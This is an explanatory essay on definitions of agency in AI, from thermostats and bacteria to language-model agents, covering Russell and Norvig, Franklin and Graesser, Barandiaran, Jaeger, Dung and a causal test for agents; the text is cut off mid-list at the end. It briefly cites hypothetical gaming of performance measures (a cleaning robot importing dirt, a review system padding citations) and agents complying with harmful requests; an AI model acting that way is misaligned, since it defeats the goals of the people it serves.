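# What makes an AI system agentic: the definition and its use from simple controllers to large language models

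## What "agent", "agency" and "agentic" mean

In artificial intelligence (AI), agency is a system's capacity to act on its own in a context. A system that has this capacity to some degree is an agent, and "agentic" is the adjective. Computer scientists have applied these words for decades to robots, game-playing programs and software that sorts email. Since about 2023, many people have used them more narrowly for programs that combine a large language model with tools such as a web browser and work through a task in many steps. (A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues.) *What is Agentic AI?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes agentic systems in roughly this way, as ones that plan, use tools and adapt to feedback. Such programs also fit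 the broad definition, as do many older and simpler systems, though how many depends on how one interprets each part of the definition.

### The definition in four parts

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways a student could produce a literature review. With a search engine, the student types queries, clicks on results, reads the papers, looks through their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. With a more agentic system, the student only enters the topic. The system searches the internet for related work and compiles the review, so the student doesn't need to pick the relevant papers and has no chance to. In 2023 the nearest example was WebGPT, an OpenAI language model with access to a browser, which could do this "to some extent". Web search is now ordinary work for such systems. The *International AI Safety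 Report 2026* (2026) mentions Manus, a popular agent that searches the web, develops software and makes purchases online.

Agency is primarily a capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. The review system is therefore still an agent when it sits idle overnight because nobody has entered a topic. Capacities also come in degrees, so Chan and colleagues decline to draw a line between agents and everything else. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency and call the review system "more agentic" than the search engine, which leaves open whether the search engine has a little agency too.

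In the widest sense recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anything that changes something else acts on it, as acid acts on metal, so agency is nearly everywhere. Philosophers usually use "agency" much more narrowly, to mean performing intentional actions. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, you have acted, because you meant to turn on the light.

AI researchers mostly work with a notion that lies between those two. The standard definition comes from Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), long the field's most popular textbook: an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on that environment through effectors. A person has eyes and hands, for example, and a robot has cameras and motors. The definition does not require intentions, but it does require a route from input to output. The search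 engine has such a route too, since it takes in a query and displays a list of links, so the ability to act is not enough to distinguish the student's two options.

The words "on their own" matter more, and they can mean two things. In everyday use, a machine is autonomous when no human controls it from moment to moment. Russell and Norvig note this sense in a footnote but adopt a stronger one, in which a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. Their example is a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia, where it shows the wrong time. If the manufacturer had somehow known the date of the trip and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment, the clock would have behaved perfectly, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the designer. In their terms, an agent that relies entirely on built-in knowledge, and so can ignore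 what it perceives, "lacks autonomy".

The literature review shows why both senses matter. A program that downloads the same twenty papers every time, from its programmer's list, is autonomous in the everyday sense because it needs no human while it runs. It has no autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, because nothing it finds in one paper affects which paper it opens next. Both senses fit a description of autonomy as the extent to which a system acts without outside direction or control, since that direction can come from a person at the keyboard or from a designer who has fixed every move in advance. Chan and colleagues conclude that factory robots are autonomous without having agency. Many of these robots run for long periods without an operator, but they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Russell and Norvig's definition would count any such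 robot that has sensors as an agent, so the two accounts classify these robots differently.

The last part, the context, is everything outside the system that it can sense or affect. AI researchers call this the environment, and it need not be physical. Russell and Norvig compare a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt with a program that flies a simulated Boeing 747. The robot works under constant lighting and can only accept or reject each part, while the program must choose among a wide variety of actions in real time. In their view, the complexity of the environment matters, not whether it is real or artificial. Agency also depends on the context in a more basic way. If someone disconnects the review system from the internet, the same software has nothing to search.

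### From goals and policies to scaffolds

An algorithm is a finite procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Every AI system runs on algorithms, including the search engine and the review system.

A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from Russell and Norvig's book, writes it as a function:

f : P* → A

Here P* is the set of all possible sequences of observations and A is the set of available actions. One could in principle write the function as a table that lists an action for every possible history. Russell and Norvig estimate that such a table for chess would need about 35^100 entries, a number with 155 digits. Real agents instead compute entries as they need them. Similarly, a table of numbers and their square roots would be infinite, but a calculator can compute any given root with a program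 of a few lines. The policy specifies which action the system takes after each history, and the algorithm is the procedure that computes that action, so a system can be both an algorithm and an agent.

A system's goal is the outcome that its behaviour tends to bring about, or that someone has set for it. Russell and Norvig judge an agent by a performance measure, which outside observers choose and the agent itself need not contain. They warn that if a cleaning robot is judged by the amount of dirt it collects, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. Similarly, a review system judged by the number of papers it cites could raise its score by adding unnecessary citations.

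Economists call the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts the principal. In their theory, the principal delegates a task without specifying how to do it, and the two have different incentives and knowledge. The student with a topic is a principal in this sense. Chan and colleagues base much of their notion of agency on this relation, with humans as principals and algorithmic systems as agents. They particularly emphasize underspecification, which means that the principal tells the agent what to achieve but not how.

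In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, underspecification is part of the method. The designer supplies no examples of correct behaviour. The agent acts, the environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward, and over many rounds the agent's policy shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the objective as collecting as much reward as possible along the way. This does not always require the best policy for every situation, because the agent may never meet many of them. A developer could train a review system this way by rewarding finished reviews that experts rate highly and letting the system learn the order of the searches.

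Reinforcement learning is one way to build an agent. Another is to surround a language model, which on its own produces text, with a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. For example, when the model produces a command to search for papers, the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. IEEE's *Agentic AI*, an overview by the engineers' professional association, identifies this loop of acting on the model's output and feeding back the result as the difference from an ordinary chat model.

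The agent is therefore the whole assembly, and it can behave differently from the model inside it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models operating as chatbots. This gives developers a practical reason to distinguish an agent from the model inside it, even though whether to call a system an agent is partly a matter of words.

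### What agency does not include

The working definition does not require consciousness. Chan and colleagues set aside experience, pleasure and pain, and claim only that some algorithmic systems act in the relevant sense. It is harder to say whether agency requires beliefs and desires, conscious or not. On the standard philosophical theory, an action is intentional if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no obvious obstacle to this kind of agency in AI if we may ascribe such states whenever doing so predicts behaviour well. If agency instead requires real internal states with the right content, it is far from obvious that any AI system qualifies.

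Moral responsibility is a further, separate matter. Under what Brey (2014) calls the standard conception, only adult, rational human beings are moral agents, and young children and animals are not. Yet a toddler who pulls a vase off a table has still done something. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build and profit from these systems. Chan and colleagues share this worry but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who think AI systems cannot have agency will not notice when they are handing over their own. The principals of an AI system can be held responsible for what it does, just as employers can be liable for harm their employees cause. This reply is persuasive as long as "agency" is understood in a weak sense, whereas a company that blamed its software for a bad decision would be relying on a much stronger one.

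An agent does not need to be very intelligent either. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still acts, but badly, going through the motions of plugging the nest without the ball. An agent also does not need a body. The review system has none, and its observations and actions are strings of bits.

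### From actors to language models

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word's first indexed appearance in AI to 1973. That year, *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) proposed building all computation out of "actors" that send one another messages. It described each actor as "an active agent" that performs its part on cue, following a script. Numbers, functions and databases all counted as actors. This use of "agent" was far wider than today's, and acting on cue from a script is nearly the opposite of acting on one's own.

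Agents became a research field of their own in the 1990s. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) surveyed the field in *Intelligent agents* and found two uses of the word. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system that operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes around it and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. The stronger sense adds concepts normally applied to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. One future scenario they imagined resembles the literature review. In it, a digital assistant points out an unfamiliar article related to the user's work, confers with other assistants and fetches a technical report. The consultancy Ovum predicted an agent industry worth some 3.5 billion dollars by 2000, but the word still had no settled definition. Wooldridge and Jennings report Hewitt's remark that the question of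 what an agent is embarrasses this field just as the question of what intelligence is embarrasses AI as a whole, and they warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term.

Researchers in reinforcement learning meanwhile adopted the word for any system that learns by acting. Language models were the last of these systems to be called agents. IEEE dates the current form of agentic AI to 2023, when models became able to reliably issue commands for other software to execute and to take in longer texts at once. These two developments made it practical to let a language model control the loop. Bent argues that the word is no longer useful, citing two papers from one AI conference that both have "agents" in their titles. One describes several language models that work in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other uses reinforcement learning to train agents to play hide and seek and to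 find treasure.

Every agent in AI runs on instructions, so what distinguishes an agent from a mere algorithm must be what those instructions enable the system to do, or how much they leave open. A review of research on accountability, which Chan and colleagues quote, defines algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". Chan and colleagues accept this as accurate for many purposes, but object that it leaves out how systems that learn from data respond to their surroundings and produce results nobody foresaw. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't identify which feature makes a system an agent.

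The other question is how wide the definition should be. Russell and Norvig count even a clock as a "degenerate" agent that perceives nothing. They can include it because they offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Bent's proposal would exclude the clock, because it requires an agent to have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through plans of several steps, and keep a record of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. A search engine that handles each query independently fails the last requirement. The wide definition lets researchers use the same vocabulary for a clock, a chess program, a language model with a browser and machines that nobody has built yet. But if all of these are agents, people may learn little about a system from hearing that it is one.

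## A payroll program, a thermostat and a bacterium: where agency begins

Once a month, a payroll program reads a file of hours worked, calculates how much the company owes each employee and issues the payments. Few people would call it an agent, but it meets Russell and Norvig's definition if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. So does every other program. Franklin and Graesser (1996) noticed this problem in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* and looked for a definition that would distinguish agents from ordinary programs. When they told people that they worked on autonomous agents, they were used to hearing that these sounded just like computer programs.

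Franklin and Graesser began by collecting the definitions in use at the time and trying several of them on the payroll program. Pattie Maes, a pioneer of agent research at MIT, required a complex, changing environment and a set of goals, and they could not tell whether this excluded payroll. IBM required "some degree of independence or autonomy", and they asked whether a payroll program would have that if it started itself on a certain day of the month. Brustoloni's definition was too narrow, because it required action in the real world and so excluded all software. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted that this was true of their own.

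### The test, clause by clause

They define an autonomous agent as a system that is situated in an environment and is part of it. The agent senses this environment and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later.

Whether a system is an agent depends on its environment, because an agent must be situated in one. A robot whose only sensors are cameras, for example, is not an agent in the dark. An agent must also sense and act for itself, so no one else should have to feed it input or interpret and use its output. "Over time" means continually, for some period. A software agent, once started, typically runs until it stops itself. The agenda can come from evolution, as an animal's drives do, or from a designer who built the goals in. Much of the later dispute about agency concerns whether such goals count as the system's "own".

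The payroll program fails two of these clauses. The payments it issues in May normally have no effect on the hours it reads in June, so its output does not affect its later input. It also does not operate over time, since it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons. But Franklin and Graesser thought that one that corrected text as the user typed might well be an agent. It would run for as long as the document was open, and each correction would change the text it read next. Whether a program is an agent therefore cannot be determined from its task alone, since both spell checkers do the same job.

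Two small changes would also make the payroll program qualify as an agent. Suppose it calculates tax from running totals for the year, so that in June it reads figures it wrote in May, and suppose it keeps running in the background, checking the date until payday. It would then satisfy both clauses, although it would do the same arithmetic as before. Franklin and Graesser might not mind, since they expected their definition to fail in borderline cases. But the two clauses that exclude the original program evidently test how closely it is connected to its surroundings, and a program can be closely connected to them while deciding very little.

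A thermostat passes the test as it stands. If it is set to 20 degrees, it turns the heating on when its sensor registers a lower temperature. This warms the room, which changes what the sensor registers next, and the thermostat turns the heating off again. It runs all winter without anyone feeding it readings or carrying out its decisions. The manufacturer and the householder gave it its agenda, which is to keep the room at 20 degrees. Franklin and Graesser accept that it "satisfies all the requirements of the definition", and that a bacterium does too.

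They place the thermostat at the low end of agency because it has only one or two senses, a single action and "an absurdly simple control structure". Humans and some animals are at the high end, with many senses, many possible actions and, unlike a thermostat, conflicting drives. The definition only sorts systems into agents and non-agents, and the ranking depends on how much sensing, acting and control each agent has.

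Franklin and Graesser acknowledged that their class of agents, which includes the thermostat, was "too large to be useful as is". They proposed dividing it up with adjectives, as in learning agents, mobile agents or planning agents. A simple thermostat is none of these. Under their definition, an agent can also contain other agents. One of their examples is Sumpy, a program that moves through a computer's file system, compresses files, backs them up and goes to sleep when the computer is busy. A separate component handles each of these four jobs. Each component senses, acts and has a simple agenda, so it counts as an agent, as does Sumpy as a whole.

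### Initiative and belief

The thermostat only partly meets the weak notion of agency that Wooldridge and Jennings had set out a year earlier. It has some autonomy and reactivity, since it runs without an operator and reacts promptly to the temperature. But a simple thermostat lacks social ability, because it has no language for communicating with other agents, and proactiveness, because it only responds to the temperature.

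This last point is also awkward for Franklin and Graesser. Under their definition, every agent is "goal-oriented", which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment. A thermostat doesn't seem to meet that description. Either it isn't goal-oriented in this sense, and so isn't an agent, or a system can be goal-oriented while only responding to its environment.

The strong notion of agency, with its beliefs and intentions, does not by itself exclude simple machines, because people can describe almost anything in these terms. Wooldridge and Jennings quote an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who said that one could coherently treat a light switch as a "(very cooperative) agent" that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. This description fits everything the switch does, but "it does not buy us anything", since we already understand the mechanism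 well enough to explain it more simply.

Wooldridge and Jennings reserve the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description includes beliefs, desires and the like. A thermostat does not qualify, because saying that a circuit closes below 20 degrees is simpler than saying that the thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it to be warmer.

This makes agency depend partly on what the observer knows. Wooldridge and Jennings remark that the more we know about a system, the less we need to explain it by its beliefs and desires. Someone who didn't know how a thermostat worked might therefore have reason to call it an agent, while a heating engineer would not. But knowledge doesn't always remove the need for such explanations. Even someone with a complete technical description of a computer would hardly use that description to explain why clicking an icon opens a menu.

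### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

In the late 1950s the biologist David Rogers filmed a white blood cell crawling among red blood cells after a bacterium. The white cell follows the zigzagging bacterium until it catches and engulfs it. The John Templeton Foundation (2023), a charity that funds research, describes this film in a report on biological agency, which it defines as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment. According to the report, agency seems to be a real and general characteristic of living things, but biologists have no widely accepted theory of what it is or how it arises.

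In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde quote Franklin and Graesser's definition along with several others, and object that most of these rely on intuitive notions such as sensing, action and goal. For instance, we can't tell whether a thermostat has its own agenda without knowing what would make an agenda its own. They propose three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and they think meeting all three is enough.

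Their condition of individuality requires that a system distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer. A desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues considered two ways to make this precise and found counterexamples to both. Perhaps the agent is whatever supplies the energy for the movement. But a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind, and it is still flying somewhere. Or perhaps statistics could show which side has more influence on the other. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in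 almost the same way after the first split second, and only one of them is performing an action. They settled on a weaker idea, that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it interacts with its environment:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical because the change in each state depends on both states. The asymmetry is in the equation for p, which stands for some of the conditions in Q. The agent's own state changes these conditions during a limited time T. In the diver's case, a few muscle movements replace the conditions of standing on solid ground with those of free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

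Normativity, the remaining condition, requires the system to regulate its interactions according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they do not serve any norm that the body generates, so they are not actions. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

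| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards nutrients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten isn't an agent in this interaction because its mother does the warming. The kitten does benefit by its own standards, since it needs to stay warm.

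The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella, which are long, thin filaments. Rotation in one direction drives it forwards, and rotation in the other makes it tumble and point somewhere new. It tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar around it is rising, so it travels further towards the sugar than away from it and, on average, moves up the gradient. It has no information about where it is. It senses only the rise and fall of the sugar concentration over time, so only an observer sees the gradient in space.

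This behaviour meets all three conditions. The bacterium is an individual because its metabolism produces and repairs its membrane and the molecules inside, which in turn keep the metabolism going. It is the source of the interaction because it changes how often its flagella reverse, which affects how much sugar it encounters. The norm also comes from the metabolism. Sugar keeps the chemical reactions running, and a bacterium that goes without food for too long falls apart. Some sugar concentrations are therefore better for it than others, regardless of how an observer describes its behaviour.

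The thermostat isn't among the five cases, but Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not model agency with systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside. A thermostat is such a system, because a person set its target of 20 degrees. If someone turns the dial down to 10, it will let the room go cold just as reliably as it kept it warm. If it breaks, the householder is the one affected. The thermostat arguably does better on asymmetry, since it switches the heating on and off, but its individuality is doubtful. Nothing in it makes or repairs its parts, and whoever draws the diagram decides whether the boiler belongs to the system or to its environment. Definitions based on cause and effect use other criteria. Barandiaran and colleagues give optimisation according to an externally fixed function as an example of a norm imposed from outside, and that also describes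 much of machine learning.

The contrast with the bacterium is less sharp than it looks. Barandiaran and colleagues specify that the bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolism, and they think the agent as a whole must do the regulating. A subsystem that followed a fixed norm regardless of the rest of the organism's state would act on the organism like an outside constraint. A bacterium whose swimming mechanism did not respond to its metabolism would therefore be much like a living cell with a thermostat in it. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of such reflexes open, so their clearest example of an agent depends on a biochemical detail, the link between its metabolism and its swimming.

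They also do not restrict agency to living things. They consider life sufficient for agency, but other self-sustaining networks, such as habits or patterns of brain activity, might be too. A robot could in principle be an agent if its behaviour formed such a network. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, continues this project by tracing agency from the first self-maintaining cells to human autonomy.

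### Whether algorithms can act

Jaeger (2023) takes a stricter view of agency in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology, argues that algorithms can imitate action but never act, even inside a robot. On this view, an agent must have goals of its own, the most basic of which is to continue existing. Organisms have this goal because they constantly manufacture themselves. Algorithms don't, and people supply their instructions, their objectives and the machines they run on. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm "always acts on behalf of an agent" and would prefer that nobody used the term "AI agent". The argument doesn't require an agent to have thoughts or intentions, so a bacterium qualifies.

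Self-manufacture is circular. In a cell, metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into their working shapes only in the regulated fluid inside the cell. The cell regulates this fluid by moving substances across its membrane, which it needs proteins and fats to build. The machinery that reads the cell's genes is also a product of reading those genes. Computers have no such circle, because their designers keep software and hardware separate so that one machine can run many programs. Jaeger adds that one can store, erase and reload an algorithm indefinitely without affecting how well it works, whereas a cell has to keep working to continue existing.

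Programmers can simulate this circular organisation, and Jaeger acknowledges that they have long known how to produce self-copying patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. But Jaeger still considers this imitation, because the simulation runs on hardware it did not make, under rules someone else provided. There are also mathematical arguments that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete.

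Language models now work from vague instructions every day, which counts against another part of the case. Jaeger holds that algorithms are confined to a "small world" where every possible problem is well defined, so they cannot deal with ambiguity or ill-defined tasks. That weakness doesn't affect the argument about goals, which, if sound, applies however well a system performs.

Jaeger's argument is weakest where it infers that something that acts on someone's behalf does not itself act. Franklin and Graesser distinguish two common uses of "agent", one who acts and one who acts in place of another with permission, and note that the second kind also acts. A lawyer who files a client's lawsuit has acted, even though the goal was the client's. Jaeger could answer that the lawyer also has personal goals and can turn the case down, while an algorithm has only the goals that people gave it. That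 answer is reasonable, but it depends entirely on the claim that goals given to an algorithm cannot be its own.

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker reaches Jaeger's conclusion about machines by a different argument, which *Machine Intentions* reconstructs. She argues that an original agent must be able to form intentions, and that this requires a first-person perspective because intending consists in endorsing thoughts like "I shall do A". She holds that machines necessarily lack this perspective. Bacteria presumably lack it too, so anyone who wants to count the bacterium as an agent but not the machine needs something like Jaeger's premise about self-manufacture rather than Baker's argument.

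Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, reject both kinds of requirement. They say an agent must be able to change state in response to a stimulus (interactivity), change state without a stimulus (autonomy), and change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). It doesn't need life, free will or mental states, and it doesn't matter where its goals come from. They are mainly interested in moral agency, and accept that their approach makes some artificial systems moral agents.

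A simple thermostat fails this test, since it does nothing without a change in temperature and never alters its own rule. A thermostat that learns when people are at home might pass. But Floridi and Sanders add that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. The householder sees the learning thermostat change its rules, while the engineer who wrote its program sees one fixed rule that includes instructions for updating a table of times. Both descriptions are accurate, but the thermostat is an agent only under the householder's.

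Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), measures agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A system can score high on one and low on another, so there may be no answer to which of two systems is more of an agent overall. A system needs only a little goal-directedness to be an agent at all. It has this if it seeks certain states in many different situations and maintains them against disturbances, so that attributing goals to it helps people understand or predict its behaviour.

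A pocket calculator does not meet this minimum, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. Chess programs do, and so do bacteria, which reliably avoid harmful substances. Dung doesn't discuss thermostats here, but a thermostat seems to qualify too, because it brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone has opened a window. Shoham's complaint about the light switch applies here, since talking about a goal adds little to what the wiring diagram already explains. Dung answers such worries by arguing that minimal goal-directedness is an objective pattern in behaviour, which exists whether or not anyone finds it convenient to talk about goals.

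Dung wants an account of agency to be neutral about origins and materials, so that an agent could be evolved or engineered, and made of cells or silicon. It could still turn out that only living things are agents, but that would be an empirical discovery, which a definition should not guarantee. Dung openly assumes that artificial agency is conceptually possible, reasoning that a theory that excluded it could not describe how AI systems differ from one another.

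Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature on artificial agents makes this assumption without asking whether artificial agency is possible. Dung does give a reason, but it concerns only usefulness. Jaeger could accept all five dimensions as a good way to measure how closely a machine imitates an agent. To go further, Dung, like Floridi and Sanders, needs the premise that what a system does now, under a suitable description, is enough to make it an agent. Jaeger needs the premise that a system acts only if its goals arise from its self-manufacture. Observing more bacteria or thermostats would not establish either premise.

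### What makes a goal a system's own

The authors who disagree about the thermostat mean different things by "own". For Franklin and Graesser, an agenda is a system's own if it is built into the system and guides what the system does, wherever it came from. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a norm is a system's own if it arises from the way the system keeps itself going. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to". Applying this to goals gives a more demanding sense, in which a goal is a system's own only if the system could have taken up a different one.

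Jaeger moves between the last two senses. Jaeger's statement that organisms from bacteria to humans "define and pursue their own goals" suggests that they choose those goals. But a bacterium doesn't choose to stay alive. In Jaeger's account, it has that goal because of what it is, and nobody gave it the goal. This is a good reason to think that the goal is the bacterium's own. Under the demanding sense, though, neither the bacterium nor the thermostat would qualify.

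One might object that natural selection gave the bacterium its norm, much as a manufacturer gave the thermostat its purpose. Franklin and Graesser treat these two origins as equivalent. The best reply for Barandiaran and colleagues is that their definition does not mention origins. If chemists assembled a bacterium from scratch, it would still starve without sugar, so it would have norms of its own even though someone had designed it. The thermostat's problem is therefore that it carries on in the same way whether its norm is good for it, bad for it or irrelevant to it, not that someone else set the norm. The room's temperature is almost always irrelevant to the thermostat.

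A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger has a built-in agenda, and some of its behaviour keeps it running, so Franklin and Graesser would count it as an agent. By the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues it falls short, though by less than the thermostat does. If the robot fails to reach the charger, its parts stay as they were and anyone can pick it up and charge it, whereas the processes inside a bacterium run down for good when they lose one another's support.

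Much of this dispute is about words. If they kept the three senses apart, Franklin and Graesser could agree with Jaeger that the thermostat has a built-in target, that the target does nothing for the thermostat's survival, and that the thermostat has no choice about it. They could still disagree about whether to call the thermostat an agent. Which sense is best depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a program will keep running and affect its own input can use the wide sense, while a biologist who studies how the first cells came to act needs the narrower one.

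Dung and Jaeger also disagree about what is possible. Dung argues that if agency required a particular material, an AI system that matched a human in behaviour and function would not be an agent, which seems implausible. Jaeger thinks that case will not arise, because an algorithm that cannot set its own goals will never match a human. Jaeger expects a truly general artificial intelligence, if anyone ever creates one, to come out of a biological laboratory. This is a prediction about what engineers can build, and it could turn out to be false whatever it means for a system's goals to be its "own".

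## A mouse on ice and a path through a grid: formal tests for agency

Observing a thermostat more closely will not show whether its goal is its own. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that avoids this question. Roughly, it defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The researchers, most of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wanted a way to recognise agents because a system that pursues a goal competently can become dangerous in situations its designers did not anticipate.

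### The mouse and the cheese

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one, and the mouse must go left or right. The floor is icy. With probability 0.75 the mouse goes where it intended, and otherwise it slips and ends up on the opposite side. It can therefore get the cheese either by choosing the correct side and not slipping, or by choosing the wrong side and slipping:

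going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants the cheese should go right, because the cheese is there with a probability of 0.9. If someone changes that probability to 0.1, the results of going left and right swap, and the mouse should go left. It should also aim left if only the ice changes, so that it ends up where it intended with a probability of just 0.25, because it will then usually slip to the right. If both probabilities change, it should aim right again.

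A clockwork mouse that always goes right would get the cheese 70% of the time in the original world. A mouse that has learned the odds would do equally well, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching them there. The difference appears only when someone changes the world and gives both mice a chance to learn about the change.

The mouse needs a chance to learn that the cheese has moved. One way to provide it is to move the cheese for a whole series of trials, wait until the mouse has stopped learning, and then record which way it goes. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese in a single trial after the learning is over, even a clever mouse will go right as usual, because it has no way of knowing about the move. When there are several agents, some may know about a change while others do not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to these cases.

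### How the algorithms find decisions and goals

Kenton and colleagues turned this idea into two algorithms that can be used without knowing in advance which parts of a system make decisions. Someone has to supply a list of variables and the results of experiments on them. The mouse's world has three ordinary variables: the direction it chooses (D), its position afterwards (X), and its utility (U), which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The direction affects the position, which affects the utility.

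Each of these variables has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for the utility is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for the direction is the mouse's policy. Causal modelers often assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For instance, the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Agents are an exception, because the mouse's policy depends on how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is likely to be.

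The procedure has four steps:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. With six variables, there are 30 such checks. They reveal that the policy responds to the ice and to the location of the cheese.
2. Find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up, the policy stops responding to the ice, so the mouse cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Nothing further along the chain depends on the cheese, so there is no similar way to show that the cheese was only a means.
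3. Check that the policy responds because of what the choice brings about. If the mouse lands on a random side whichever way it sets off, its policy stops responding to the location of the cheese too.
4. Label the direction as a decision and the cheese as the utility that the decision serves. The position is neither. Decisions and utilities that are linked in this way belong to the same agent.

If one thing merely causes another, and no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithms find no decisions and therefore no agents.

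### The rock, the thermostat and the frozen policy

Kenton and colleagues do not count a rock as an agent, even if it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. They do count humans, because people usually change what they do when they learn that their actions have different consequences.

Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what one includes in the system. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the temperature falls below 20 degrees. The room then gets colder, and the heater stays on. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so on its own it isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

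Kenton and colleagues require a system to cope when its own actions start to have different effects, as well as when its surroundings change. A thermostat copes well with an open window, which changes the temperature but not the heater's effect on it. That is enough for Dung's minimal goal-directedness, but not for this test. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss the bacterium, but it might do better than the thermostat. If a bacterium's swimming depended on its metabolism and sugar stopped feeding it, its swimming would change too.

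Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning systems as they do the thermostat. They count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the policy it produces. Training would produce a different policy if the system's actions had different effects. But developers often freeze the policy after training, and it then behaves as before even if its actions start to have the opposite effects. A policy that had learned to notice such changes and adjust to them while running could presumably still count as an agent.

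Under the causal definition, a program could play a game brilliantly without being an agent, even though the training that produced it was one. Kenton and colleagues consider this seemingly odd result an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is useful to a developer who can still retrain the system, but someone who has to deal with the finished product may care more about what it will do next than about how it was trained. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the causal definition but also requires the system to be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes, which a simple thermostat cannot do, however clever its designers were.

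### What the proofs assume

Kenton and colleagues proved that their algorithms identify the decisions, utilities and agents correctly, provided that five assumptions hold:

- Each group of connected decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- Agents always choose what is best for them, however the experimenter changes the mechanisms.
- When two options are equally good, an agent always picks the same one. The mouse faces such a tie if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side.
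- Only decisions respond to other mechanisms for the sake of their own effects.
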